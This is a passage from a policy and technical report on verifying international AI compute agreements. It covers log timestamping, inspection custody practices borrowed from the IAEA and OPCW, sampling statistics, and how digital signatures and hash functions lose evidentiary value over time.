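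Each side can also record when it receives the other's hashes, which is how Cankaya's design dates the output of a tap that doesn't send timestamps. This requires no outside authority, and in 2036 each government can rely on its own notes. A neutral inspector would have more trouble dating a record if the two sets of notes disagreed. The parties should therefore exchange signed receipts every day and investigate any difference of more than, say, ten minutes while people still remember what happened. Cankaya also raises the possibility of having the taps sign Merkle roots, in case the prover discards some hashes before they reach the verifier.

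Publishing log heads would also let outsiders check the dates. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues imagined the eastern and western hemispheres each building a tree by its own rules, broadcasting the root every hour and combining the two roots. Anyone could combine them, so no central service would be needed. Two rival states could do this with their compute logs and print the combined root in newspapers in both countries. To back-date a record, one government would have to alter newspapers in the other's libraries.

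The exchange can also prove that a record was written no earlier than a certain time. If an entry in the Chinese log includes the American root published at 14:00, nobody can have written that entry before 14:00, provided that the Americans did not leak the root early. If the American log then includes the resulting Chinese root at 15:00, nobody can have written the entry after 15:00. The two governments would have dated the record to within an hour, each relying only on its own clock and log.

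## How do records reach an inspectorate?

If two governments exchange hashes of their logs every day, each can later prove that a log existed when its hash was exchanged, but the hashes don't reveal what the logs contain. An inspectorate therefore has to see at least some of the data, and it can do so in three ways. The operator can send full copies, inspectors can read the records at the data centre while the operator watches, or the operator can send only commitments, such as hashes, and keep the data until the inspectorate asks for a particular part.

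Full copies are the safest evidence, because the inspectorate will still have them in 2036 even if the operator has lost its own or refuses to cooperate. They are also the biggest risk to the operator, since nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. Sending full copies therefore suits records with few secrets in them, such as chip declarations and meter readings.

If inspectors read the records on site, confidential information stays in the building, but the inspectors leave with only their notes. If the operator later destroys the records, nobody can check whether the notes were right.

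Commitments protect the secrets and expose later changes, but a hash can't replace data that the operator loses or withholds.

Starting in February 2021, Iran withheld the recordings made by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cameras in Iranian nuclear facilities. Tehran offered to hand them over if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. In a later dispute, the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that all declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use. In a document for its board, the agency treated nearly a year without access to enriched uranium as a compliance matter in itself (IAEA, 2026).

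A compute agreement could adopt the same principle. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and perhaps presuming that it hides a real violation. An honest operator would then want a second copy of its records in another building, in case of fire. The rule would not stop an owner from editing data before the inspectors arrive. Investigators found that someone had done this at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory.

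### Seals, cameras and declarations at nuclear sites

States send the IAEA their declarations as full copies. By June 2025, 127 states had joined its online portal, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency sends acknowledgement letters through the portal, which keeps a history of the exchanges, so neither side can easily dispute what a state filed.

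The nuclear material itself stays at the facility. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", the assurance that nobody has moved or changed the material since inspectors last checked it. By the agency's count, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. They had to return an older type of seal to headquarters for checking, but they can check its replacement on site. The agency has also installed a new electronic seal at eight facilities in four states.

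An inspectorate could protect compute records by having the operator keep them on encrypted drives in the operator's own vault, with the inspectorate's seal on the door and a camera facing it. The inspectors could not read the drives, and the operator could not replace or destroy them without leaving signs.

The IAEA also collects data remotely from cameras and radiation sensors. In an older count, the American Nuclear Society listed 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. The cameras digitally sign their images because the data may cross networks that the facility or its government controls. The IAEA credits its monitoring systems with maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine when inspectors had trouble reaching facilities. Its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems failed less than once per thousand uses.

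Remote transmission would have prevented much of the dispute over Iran's recordings. Even if a government cuts the link, the agency keeps the images it has already received. For the same reason, a compute inspectorate should receive hashes and meter readings as soon as the equipment produces them.

Some operators may fear that a remote link could leak secrets. Baker and colleagues point to another IAEA practice, in which inspectors read a device's logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner may also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing unauthorized. For a power meter in a data centre, the inspector could copy the readings by hand or leave with a signed hash of them.

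### How chemical weapons inspectors handle samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on these weapons, often needs outside laboratories to analyse its evidence. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five for outside laboratories. If samples go off site, at least two independent laboratories analyse them. A state that suspects contamination or a mistake can test its own portion.

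The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 states as of March 2026. Each needs outside accreditation and at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. Four laboratories were suspended at the time, and the OPCW sends no real samples to a laboratory under suspension. The United States, Russia, China and Iran all have laboratories on the list, so even rival states have accepted a common standard.

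The OPCW also analyses samples that it did not collect, much as a compute inspectorate might receive logs that an operator compiled. On 28 February 2025, a drone carrying two grenades came down near a Ukrainian observation post, and Ukrainian investigators collected samples the next day. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes how its team took custody of seven of them. The team checked the Ukrainian seals, put each package inside another, added its own seals and shipped the packages to the OPCW's laboratory. Staff there opened them in front of Ukrainian observers and sent a set of portions to each of two designated laboratories, which analysed them separately. The results showed the riot-control agent CS, or related chemicals, in both grenades.

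To judge what had happened before the handover, the team compared Ukraine's custody forms with videos from several cameras and interviewed six people. Ukraine also supplied lists of hashes for the memory cards that held its digital evidence. The OPCW concluded that the chain of custody was intact. It had reached the same conclusion about three samples in OPCW (2024) and nine in OPCW (2025).

The case with nine samples involved two problems with dates. One type of camera had reset its clock during a battery change, so the team relied on other cameras that had filmed the same scenes. A witness also produced a photograph of a grenade with 02102024 in the file name, which matched the reported date of 2 October 2024. But somebody had moved the photograph to a storage device, and the team could not verify its metadata (the date and other details stored with a file), so it declined to confirm when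 the witness had taken it. An inspectorate should be equally cautious about dating a training log from a file name such as "march-2027".

Metadata are weak evidence because anyone who has a file can edit them. All the cameras and witnesses also came from one side of a war. Agreement among many recordings makes forgery harder, but a hash that an inspectorate had received in 2027 would be stronger evidence.

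When the OPCW collects its own samples, it can sometimes go back for more. After a sample from a site in Syria tested positive in August 2025, inspectors returned in January 2026 and took four more (OPCW, 2026). But inspectors can't return to a data centre in 2036 to take a new sample of a computation from 2027.

### What changes when evidence can be copied perfectly

Files are much easier to share than chemical samples, which analysis uses up and storage can change. The OPCW's scientific advisers, including Timperley and Forman, compiled tables of the substances into which chemical weapons break down. Analysis does not use up a file, and every laboratory can use the hash to confirm that it has the same data as the others.

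Confidentiality is harder to protect, however, because copying leaves no trace. A state also loses little by sending soil samples to two foreign laboratories, whereas a developer that sent them its weights would be giving away its product. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to analyse the data where they are held.

The OPCW's proficiency tests would work well for computers. An inspectorate could regularly mix jobs with known answers into the real ones it gives its checking machines. It could also expect closer agreement between machines than chemists can expect between laboratories. Two computers that repeat a calculation exactly should get identical results, so any difference would need an explanation. In the 2025 case, by contrast, one laboratory reported traces of CS in soil collected about 15 metres from a grenade, and the other did not.

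### The challenge procedure

Cankaya's 2026 design would bring the laboratory to the data. The verifier already has hashes from the network taps, and the operator has the traffic behind them. A challenge would work as follows:

1. The verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice into the data centre over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The operator delivers the matching traffic to a closed environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre. It also supplies the relevant part of its manifest and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
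3. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles it into requests, answers or files, and compares them with the manifest.
4. Each computer repeats the computation.
5. Software looks for violations, such as training disguised as customer service or the use of an unapproved model.
6. The computers compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, both sides receive the same result in a format chosen in advance. For a clean check, this could be just the list of hashes. Otherwise it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

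The environment needs at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The sets should have different hardware and software, so that one flaw does not affect them all. Together they might fill only three server racks.

Repeating AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya therefore pairs each set of these chips with a much simpler device that gives them the inputs but withholds the output the operator claimed. A compromised chip can't copy an output it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation.

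Three outcomes halt the procedure. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the parties have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers give different results from one another, no result leaves the environment and the parties investigate why.

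The third outcome can leak information. The verifier could program its computer to give a wrong answer whenever a certain bit of the model's weights is 1. Each deliberate fault would reveal one bit, so Cankaya proposes a limit on the number of faults, above which they would arouse suspicion.

The closed environment is still a design. Open problems include how to install the computers, power them and give them instructions without creating a leak. Arms-control researchers have developed simpler systems on the same principle. One, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

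Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the closed environment unnecessary. They show mathematically that a computation produced a given output, without revealing anything about the private data involved. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

### How many records must an inspector check?

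Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records are false and the inspectorate checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cankaya gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1 in 100 is false | Chance of detection if 1 in 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
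| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a larger cluster does not require more checks. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 additional chips produced zero-knowledge proofs, they could check about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

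This method would easily find the forbidden run in the 2036 case if the data still existed. The run used about 39% of the year's chip-hours. If the operator had labelled all of that time as customer service, ten random checks would have a more than 99% chance of exposing a false label.

Short violations are much harder to catch. If the whole cluster did forbidden work for one hour in a year, only one record in 8,760 would be false. Three thousand checks would have a 29% chance of finding it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 26,000 checks. If the operator repeated the violation every year for nine years, 3,000 checks a year would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Cankaya argues that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain, so a modest chance may be enough if the penalty is severe.

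These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposed a false record only half the time, the inspectorate would need about twice as many checks. The operator must also have committed to its records before the sample is chosen. Both sides should contribute to the random choice, since an inspectorate that could choose freely might target the most valuable secrets. Sampling also misses any work that the operator never logged.

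### Keeping data for years or deleting them within days

An operator can answer a challenge in 2036 only if it still has the data. That data may include users' requests, which can contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that stored data could leak and that storing it may conflict with data-protection rules. Some AI companies also offer customers a "zero data retention" option.

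Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies, which an agreement could combine:

- The operator could delete data after a short time, perhaps days, especially if checks found no discrepancies.
- Large customers could store their own data and submit them on request.
- The operator could encrypt the data and store them in the customer's own country.
- Customers with little data could simply confirm that their use was lawful. A large violation would then need an implausible number of accomplices. But these customers might not notice if the operator used a smaller model than it claimed, which would throw off the accounting of chip-hours.
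- The operator could store only a random sample.

Relying on customers to store the records would be risky for the 2036 case, because a customer might have closed by then or might have been a front for the operator from the start.

Cost is a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for one month would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, assuming the drives last a year. Storing it for nine years on such drives would add about 2%, or about 0.2% if the drives lasted all nine years.

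The harder problem is that operators may delete records within days, while disputes may arise years later. According to Cankaya, until May 2026 the US government required civilian agencies at its highest logging level to keep full copies of their network traffic, but only for 72 hours. Under a similar rule, an AI operator could lawfully delete the evidence of a forbidden run the same week, leaving the inspectorate with only hashes.

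The inspectorate could limit the damage by finishing its checks before the deletion date and keeping the signed results. Those results would still be valid in 2036, but nobody could examine the deleted data again. Cankaya values re-examination because a cheat would have to evade detection by future software as well as today's.

As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a random sample of the hashes without seeing the data, and that the operator keep only the data behind those hashes. A fixed rule would be less safe. If the rule were to keep every record whose hash begins with four zeros, the operator could make tiny changes to an incriminating record until its hash began differently. The verifier should also wait until the day's log is closed, because if it chose earlier, the operator could adjust the rest of the day's work in response.

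Even a tiny sample would be useful. If the operator in the 2036 case logged one entry per chip every ten minutes and kept the data behind one entry in 100,000, it would store about 10,500 items a year, about 4,100 of them from the forbidden run. If forbidden work occupied the whole cluster for just one hour, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one item from it survived. At the same sampling rate, the €200 million bill for nine years of traffic from a 100,000-chip cluster would fall to about €2,000.

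However, the sample might not settle a specific accusation. If the engineer remembered one small job on one night, the operator would probably have lawfully deleted the data from that job. The agreement should therefore let the inspectorate stop deletion as soon as it has doubts, without having to prove anything first.

### What a handover receipt should contain

Without a signed receipt, the operator could claim in 2036 that it had delivered a file and the inspectorate had lost it, while the inspectorate could claim that the file never arrived. Arms-control treaties require acknowledgements even for routine paperwork. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to immediately acknowledge receipt of the list of proposed inspectors.

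The OPCW's list of what it received from Ukraine in 2025 is a useful model. It gives each document a number and a page count, with separate entries for the memory cards' custody forms and hash lists. A compute receipt needs the basic transfer details that ISO/IEC 27037 covers in its Annex B, but it also has to deal with the data that stay behind. An invented receipt for one day might look like this:

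| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | J. Moreau for the operator; A. Brandt for the inspectorate |
| Time received | 15 March 2027, 00:05:04 UTC by the operator's clock and 00:05:06 by the inspectorate's |
| Delivered | Log head for 14 March, with the full SHA-256 root; 2,420,000 new entries |
| Checks on arrival | Signature and consistency proof valid; content of entries not examined |
| Known gaps | 460,000 entries missing between 02:10 and 05:55; operator reports a disk failure |
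| Data left with the operator | Network traffic and checkpoints, encrypted, in vault 2 under seal 55871; second copy at another site |
| Retention | Data behind 24 entries chosen by the inspectorate until 2037; the rest for seven days, unless the inspectorate objects |
| Permitted use | Checks under the agreement only; no copies of weights or customers' data may leave the site |
| Reservations | Inspectorate does not yet accept the explanation for the gap |
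| Signatures | Both parties, on paper and digitally; each keeps an original |

The entry for checks on arrival stops the operator from presenting the inspectorate's signature as proof that the log was true. The reservation lets the inspectorate still pursue the disk failure after signing. The retention entry lets an honest operator show in 2036 that it was allowed to delete the other data.

Both sides should add the receipt's hash to their own logs and have it timestamped, so that neither can replace the receipt later. When the data is deleted, the operator should get a second receipt that lists the data's hashes, the time of deletion and who approved it.

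## How do signatures lose their value as evidence?

The digital signatures on a receipt from March 2027 will still pass the same mathematical check in 2036. But by then, someone other than the signer may be able to produce signatures that also pass, or the information needed to rule out forgery may be lost. This can happen in six ways.

| What goes wrong | What a forger can then do | Old records that suffer |
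|---|---|---|
| The certificate expires | Nothing new without the private key | Those that nobody can date to before the expiry |
| Revocation data disappear | Use a stolen key without anyone seeing that its owner reported the theft | Those signed under the certificates concerned |
| The private key leaks | Sign anything in the owner's name, with any date | Everything signed with that key |
| Key generation proves flawed | Calculate the private key from the public one | Everything signed by any device with the flaw |
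| The hash function breaks | Swap a signed file for a twin prepared in advance | Those whose author, or whoever supplied the content, could have made a twin |
| The signature algorithm breaks | Calculate anyone's private key | Everything signed with that algorithm |

### Expired certificates and missing revocation data

Expiry does little to stop someone who has stolen a signing key, because the thief can backdate the forgery. Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, point out that the date inside a signature comes from the signer's own computer, and the signer can set it to anything. Some software does not check for expiry at all. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts, and Schneier (2023), in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, noted that Microsoft's systems had accepted the key although it had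 expired.

Issuers may also drop expired certificates from their revocation lists. An inspector in 2036 who has only the current list can't tell whether a meter's owner reported its key stolen in 2028. Customers of VSL (2026), the Dutch national metrology institute, can face a mild form of this problem. Its signed documents may open with a warning that the signer's identity was valid at the time of issue but that the software could not check for revocation. VSL says this doesn't automatically mean the document has changed. But a forgery made with a stolen key could produce the same warning.

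### DigiNotar and the false certificates

A thief with one private key can impersonate one owner. An intruder who controls a certificate authority can impersonate anybody.

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed a break-in at the company for the Dutch government. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that the problem was over. On 28 August, somebody published a false certificate for google.com that the company had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

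The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The software may also have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates and change only the key. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected servers, even an old or genuine one. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, which went bankrupt that September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

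An intruder at a chipmaker in 2035 could certify a new key for chip 204417 and backdate the certificate to 2026. An inspectorate that had saved the genuine certificate in 2026 would recognize the false one, but one that had planned to download the certificate when needed would have no way to tell which was genuine.

### ROCA and keys that were weak from the start

An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been choosing these primes from far too small a set. The flaw, known as ROCA, dates from 2012 or earlier.

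To save time, the chips chose only primes that have the same remainder as some power of 65,537 when divided by a fixed number *M*. In a small example, *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes above 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but the chips' method allows only 12 of them. The primes 227 and 293 leave 17 and 83, which are both allowed. Their product, 66,511, is part of the public key and leaves 151, which is also one of the 12. An ordinary key would have a one in four chance of leaving an allowed remainder. For a real 2,048-bit key, *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, and an ordinary key has practically no chance of passing the same test, so anyone can recognize a weak key from its public half within microseconds.

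An attacker can use the same pattern to work out where to search for the primes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core at most 141 years, so 10,000 cores could do it in about five days. Two other cryptographers thought that graphics cards could reduce the average energy cost to $2,000, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

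An attacker can exploit the flaw without touching the chip, and security certification had not caught the problem. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that the weak chips included trusted platform modules, which attest to the software a computer is running, in machines from at least four major brands. A similar flaw in AI chips would cast doubt on the attestations of a whole generation of hardware. An operator could also use such a flaw to calculate the keys of the meters that the inspectorate had installed to monitor it.

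Estonian citizens signed contracts with identity cards, and about 800,000 of these cards had weak keys produced by a flawed Infineon method. The method was at least five years old when researchers told Estonia about the flaw in August 2017, after the official warning channels had failed. Estonia continued to rely on the weak keys for about three months, until it suspended 760,000 card certificates in early November.

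### Collisions and second preimages

Signing software normally hashes a file and signs the hash, so a signature is also valid for any other file with the same hash. An attacker can exploit this with either a second preimage or a collision. *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (Romailler, 2025) gives the standard definitions: a second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a given file, and a collision is any pair of different files with the same hash.

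Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, because the attacker can choose both files. If a hash function had only 100 possible results, matching one given file would take about 100 attempts, but among any 13 files, two would probably match. SHA-1 hashes have 160 bits, so finding a second preimage by trial and error would take about 2^160 attempts, while finding a collision would take about 2^80.

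If an honest meter writes and signs a reading, a forger who wants to replace it needs a second preimage, which is a different reading with the same hash. An operator that writes its own logs needs only a collision, which is any two logs with the same hash. In 2027, it could prepare two such logs for March, one showing 8,000 chips as idle and the other showing them answering customers' questions, and give the inspectorate the hash. If the electricity readings turn out in 2036 to show heavy use, the operator can produce the second log. Otherwise, it can produce the first. Both logs match the hash, so the hash doesn't commit the operator to either one.

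Early collisions were hard to exploit in this way because the two files could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking data. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings and then calculates filler for each that makes the hashes match. The filler for SHA-1 is at most 640 bytes, which would be easy to hide in a log of several terabytes.

### MD5 and Flame

Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. In December 2008, another team demonstrated a chosen-prefix attack that gave them a false certificate authority. They used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*. From 15 January 2009, Microsoft barred the certificate authorities in its programme from using MD5, as Communications of the ACM reports, but overlooked one of its own licensing services, which kept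 signing with MD5 automatically.

The makers of Flame, a spying program that investigators discovered in the Middle East in May 2012, prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash and got Microsoft's server to sign the harmless one. They copied the signature to the other certificate, which let them sign software as Microsoft and spread Flame between computers as a Windows update. Fillinger and Stevens estimate in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that each collision took about 40,000 hours on one processor core. The attackers probably needed many collisions, because they had to predict the certificate's serial number, which depended on the millisecond at which the server issued it, as the slides *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* explain. By 2017, a smartphone could find an ordinary MD5 collision in 30 seconds, according to Stevens, Karpman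 and colleagues.

Microsoft was an honest signer, but an attacker had supplied the content. An inspectorate would be in the same position whenever it signed a receipt for an operator's data, so it should put a fresh random number at the start of everything it signs. Leurent and Peyrin note in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that an unpredictable serial number at the start of a certificate defeats the chosen-prefix attack, because the attacker has to know both beginnings before calculating the filler.

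The Flame malware was discovered eight years after the first MD5 collisions. Three years later, according to Fillinger and Stevens, nearly all software still accepted MD5 so that old signatures would still work. This also helps forgers, because they can pass off a new forgery as an old signature.

### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2025

The first theoretical attack on SHA-1 dates from 2005. The US standards institute NIST deprecated the function in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports the first actual collision, which took about 6,500 processor-years and 100 graphics-card-years. Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It* estimates that collision cost $110,000 in rented computing.

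Leurent and Peyrin followed in 2020 with a chosen-prefix collision, which took 900 gaming cards two months and cost $75,000. They used it to transfer a signature from a key in the attacker's name to one in the victim's. Romailler calculated that someone with two graphics cards at home could have repeated the attack in 2025 in about 14 months for less than $10,000. An AI operator could do it much sooner, since 20,000 of the 2020 cards would have finished the calculation in about two days, and modern AI chips are much faster. Operators, who have the strongest motive to prepare a twin, would thus also be among those best equipped to do it.

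SHA-1 remained in use for at least 15 years after the first warning about it. In 2020, customers could still buy a certificate signed with it, and many timestamping servers apparently still supported it. Leurent and Peyrin attribute the delay to the cost of switching, the long wait for a real collision and the difficulty of exploiting an ordinary collision. Members of a compute agreement will probably be just as slow unless the agreement sets a deadline for replacing an algorithm after the first credible warning.

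A break in a signature algorithm, whether by quantum computers or new mathematics, would do more damage than any of these, because a forger could fabricate a record and sign it as any device that had used the algorithm.

### Signatures that existed before the break

Each of these breaks gives forgers a new ability from a certain date, so they can't have used it to make a signature that already existed by then. A signature therefore remains good evidence if someone can show, by means that are still reliable, that it existed before the break.

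Mets and Parsovs explain why a timestamp can show that a signature's algorithm was secure at signing, even if nobody knows when the signing took place. Once an algorithm becomes insecure, it never becomes secure again. If a timestamp proves that the signature existed while the algorithm was secure, the algorithm must also have been secure when the signature was made.

Estonia's signed documents stayed valid after the ROCA flaw was discovered. Legally binding signatures there had always carried timestamps, so signers could show that they had signed before the flaw became public, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. But if a timestamp authority used the same broken algorithm as the signer, a forger can fake both the signature and the timestamp. A copy that the inspectorate received in 2027 and kept under its own control would still count as evidence, as would a hash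 printed in a newspaper or a timestamp renewed before the algorithm was broken.

A hash made with a broken hash function is useful as evidence only if it predates the break. If an inspectorate had received a log's SHA-1 hash before anyone could find collisions, the operator would still need a second preimage (a different log with the same hash) to replace the log. In 2019 GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, applied a weaker version of this test when it began to reject SHA-1 identity signatures created after 19 January of that year but continued to accept older ones. A cutoff like that can stop an outsider who needs an honest person's signature, but not an operator that signs its own records and can set its clock back to 2018.

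A timestamp is less reliable evidence that a signature is valid if the certificate can be suspended and later restored, as Estonian law allows. A signature made during the suspension is void, but it looks valid if its maker gets a timestamp after the restoration. A compute agreement could avoid this problem by never restoring a chip's certificate and issuing a new key instead.

Dating a break is harder. Cybernetica counts from the day the flaw became public, but an attacker who found it earlier could have forged signatures from the day the cards generated their keys. States do keep such methods secret. Flame's makers, almost certainly working for one or more governments, used an unpublished collision attack, although Fillinger and Stevens found it less efficient than the published ones. A cautious inspectorate would count from the first theoretical warning, which for SHA-1 means 2005 rather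 than 2017, or perhaps from a few years before that. It would then also have to discount some genuine records.

### A stolen key with no known date of theft

The rule is hard to apply to the Microsoft key from the 2023 attack. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have revoked it in March 2021. A US government review board found in 2024 that the company still had no conclusive evidence of how the hackers got it, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft still unsure how hackers stole MSA key in 2023 Exchange attack* (2024). TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reports that Microsoft at first blamed a crash dump, a file that a failing computer saves, but later said it had not found the key in one. Microsoft suspects a break-in from 2021 but has offered no specific evidence. The theft could have happened at any time in the roughly seven years between the key's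 creation and the attack.

Suppose investigators find a copy of meter 93's private key on a seized computer in 2034. The meter created the key in January 2026, and nobody knows when it leaked. Applied strictly, the rule protects none of the meter's signatures, because the key could have been stolen as early as the day the meter created it.

Evidence about the meter can change that date. If inspectors examined the meter in May 2029 and found the seal intact, and if nobody can extract the key without breaking the seal, the theft must have happened after the inspection. Every reading that the inspectorate can show it received before May 2029 can then be trusted again.

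Even without that inspection, a reading that the inspectorate received in July 2027 is stronger evidence than one that surfaced in 2036. A forger would have needed the key by July 2027 and would have had to know by then which figure to falsify. An operator that began forging only after the engineer's accusation could not have forged the 2027 reading.

Uncertainty about when a record was signed also helps a signer who wants to disown a genuine record. An operator that regretted its 2027 declaration could publish its private key in 2035 and claim that thieves had forged the declaration with a stolen key. The agreement could prevent this by treating every signature that the inspectorate received before the operator reported the theft as the operator's own. An honest operator could accept that rule if it got a daily receipt for everything filed in its name, because it would see a forged declaration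 by the next day.

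## Could quantum computers or new mathematics forge old signatures?

A forger who can solve a hard mathematical problem can calculate a device's private key from its public key, which anyone can read, instead of stealing it. A large quantum computer would solve the problems behind both main signature families, RSA and elliptic-curve. In late 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in some of today's cryptography that can apparently be exploited without a quantum computer.

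### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

The mathematician Peter Shor published the quantum method in 1994. It looks for a repeating pattern, and the toy power meter's public key, 3 and 33, is small enough to show how.

Dividing the successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and the sequence repeats every ten steps. The remainder halfway through is 23. Since 23 × 23 leaves a remainder of 1, the product 22 × 24, which is one less than 23 × 23, must be a multiple of 33. The number 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3, so 33 = 3 × 11. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case the attacker tries another.) Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.

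With that key, the forger can sign anything. When somebody altered the meter's reading so that its hash became 5, the old signature no longer matched. The forger now computes 5^7 = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the same signature the meter itself would have produced for the altered reading. Anyone who checks it computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so the altered reading passes.

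For a real RSA key, the number of steps before the sequence repeats can be hundreds of digits long, far too many for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers at once, but a measurement reveals only one result. Shor's algorithm therefore adds a step, the quantum Fourier transform, in which results that don't fit the repeating pattern cancel out. The remaining results reveal how many steps the sequence takes to repeat, usually within a few attempts.

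Elliptic-curve signatures use points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point *Q* you get by adding together that many copies of a fixed point *G*. If the private key is 7, then *Q* = 7*G*. Shor's algorithm examines combinations of the form *aG* + *bQ*. Raising *b* by 1 adds 7*G* and lowering *a* by 7 subtracts it, so doing both gives the same point. The algorithm uses the spacing of these repeats to find the 7.

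### Why hashes suffer far less

A good hash function has no such pattern to find. The best general quantum attack, Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, only reduces the number of attempts to its square root. Finding a second file with a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, or about 10^22 years at a billion steps per second. Extra machines help little because the steps have to follow one another, so a million quantum computers would be only a thousand times faster than one.

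Finding a collision takes only 2^128 attempts on ordinary computers. A quantum method could in theory reduce this to about 2^85, but it would need a quantum memory with about as many entries.

The Merkle root that the inspectorate received in 2027 would therefore still bind the operator to its records in 2036, even if every signature on it could by then be forged. But nobody has proved that SHA-256 is secure, and mathematicians broke MD5 and SHA-1 without a quantum computer.

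### How large the machine would have to be

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. Estimates of the total needed to break a key have fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney, who works at Google, lowered that estimate to about 1 million in May 2025. In March 2026, other Google researchers published an estimate for 256-bit elliptic curves, and a group from Caltech and the company Oratomic published a much lower one for a machine that uses single atoms as qubits.

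| Target or machine | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 (Gidney, 2025) | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 256-bit elliptic curve (Google, 2026) | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve (Caltech and Oratomic, 2026) | About 26,000 | A few days |
| IBM's Condor chip (2023) | 1,121 | Cannot run the attack |
| Google's Willow chip (2024) | 105 | Cannot run the attack |

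Caltech physicists held 6,100 atoms in one array in 2025 but did not compute with them. A quantum attack on old signatures would also require low error rates and days of uninterrupted operation. Machines that could crack existing encryption were still not available in December 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

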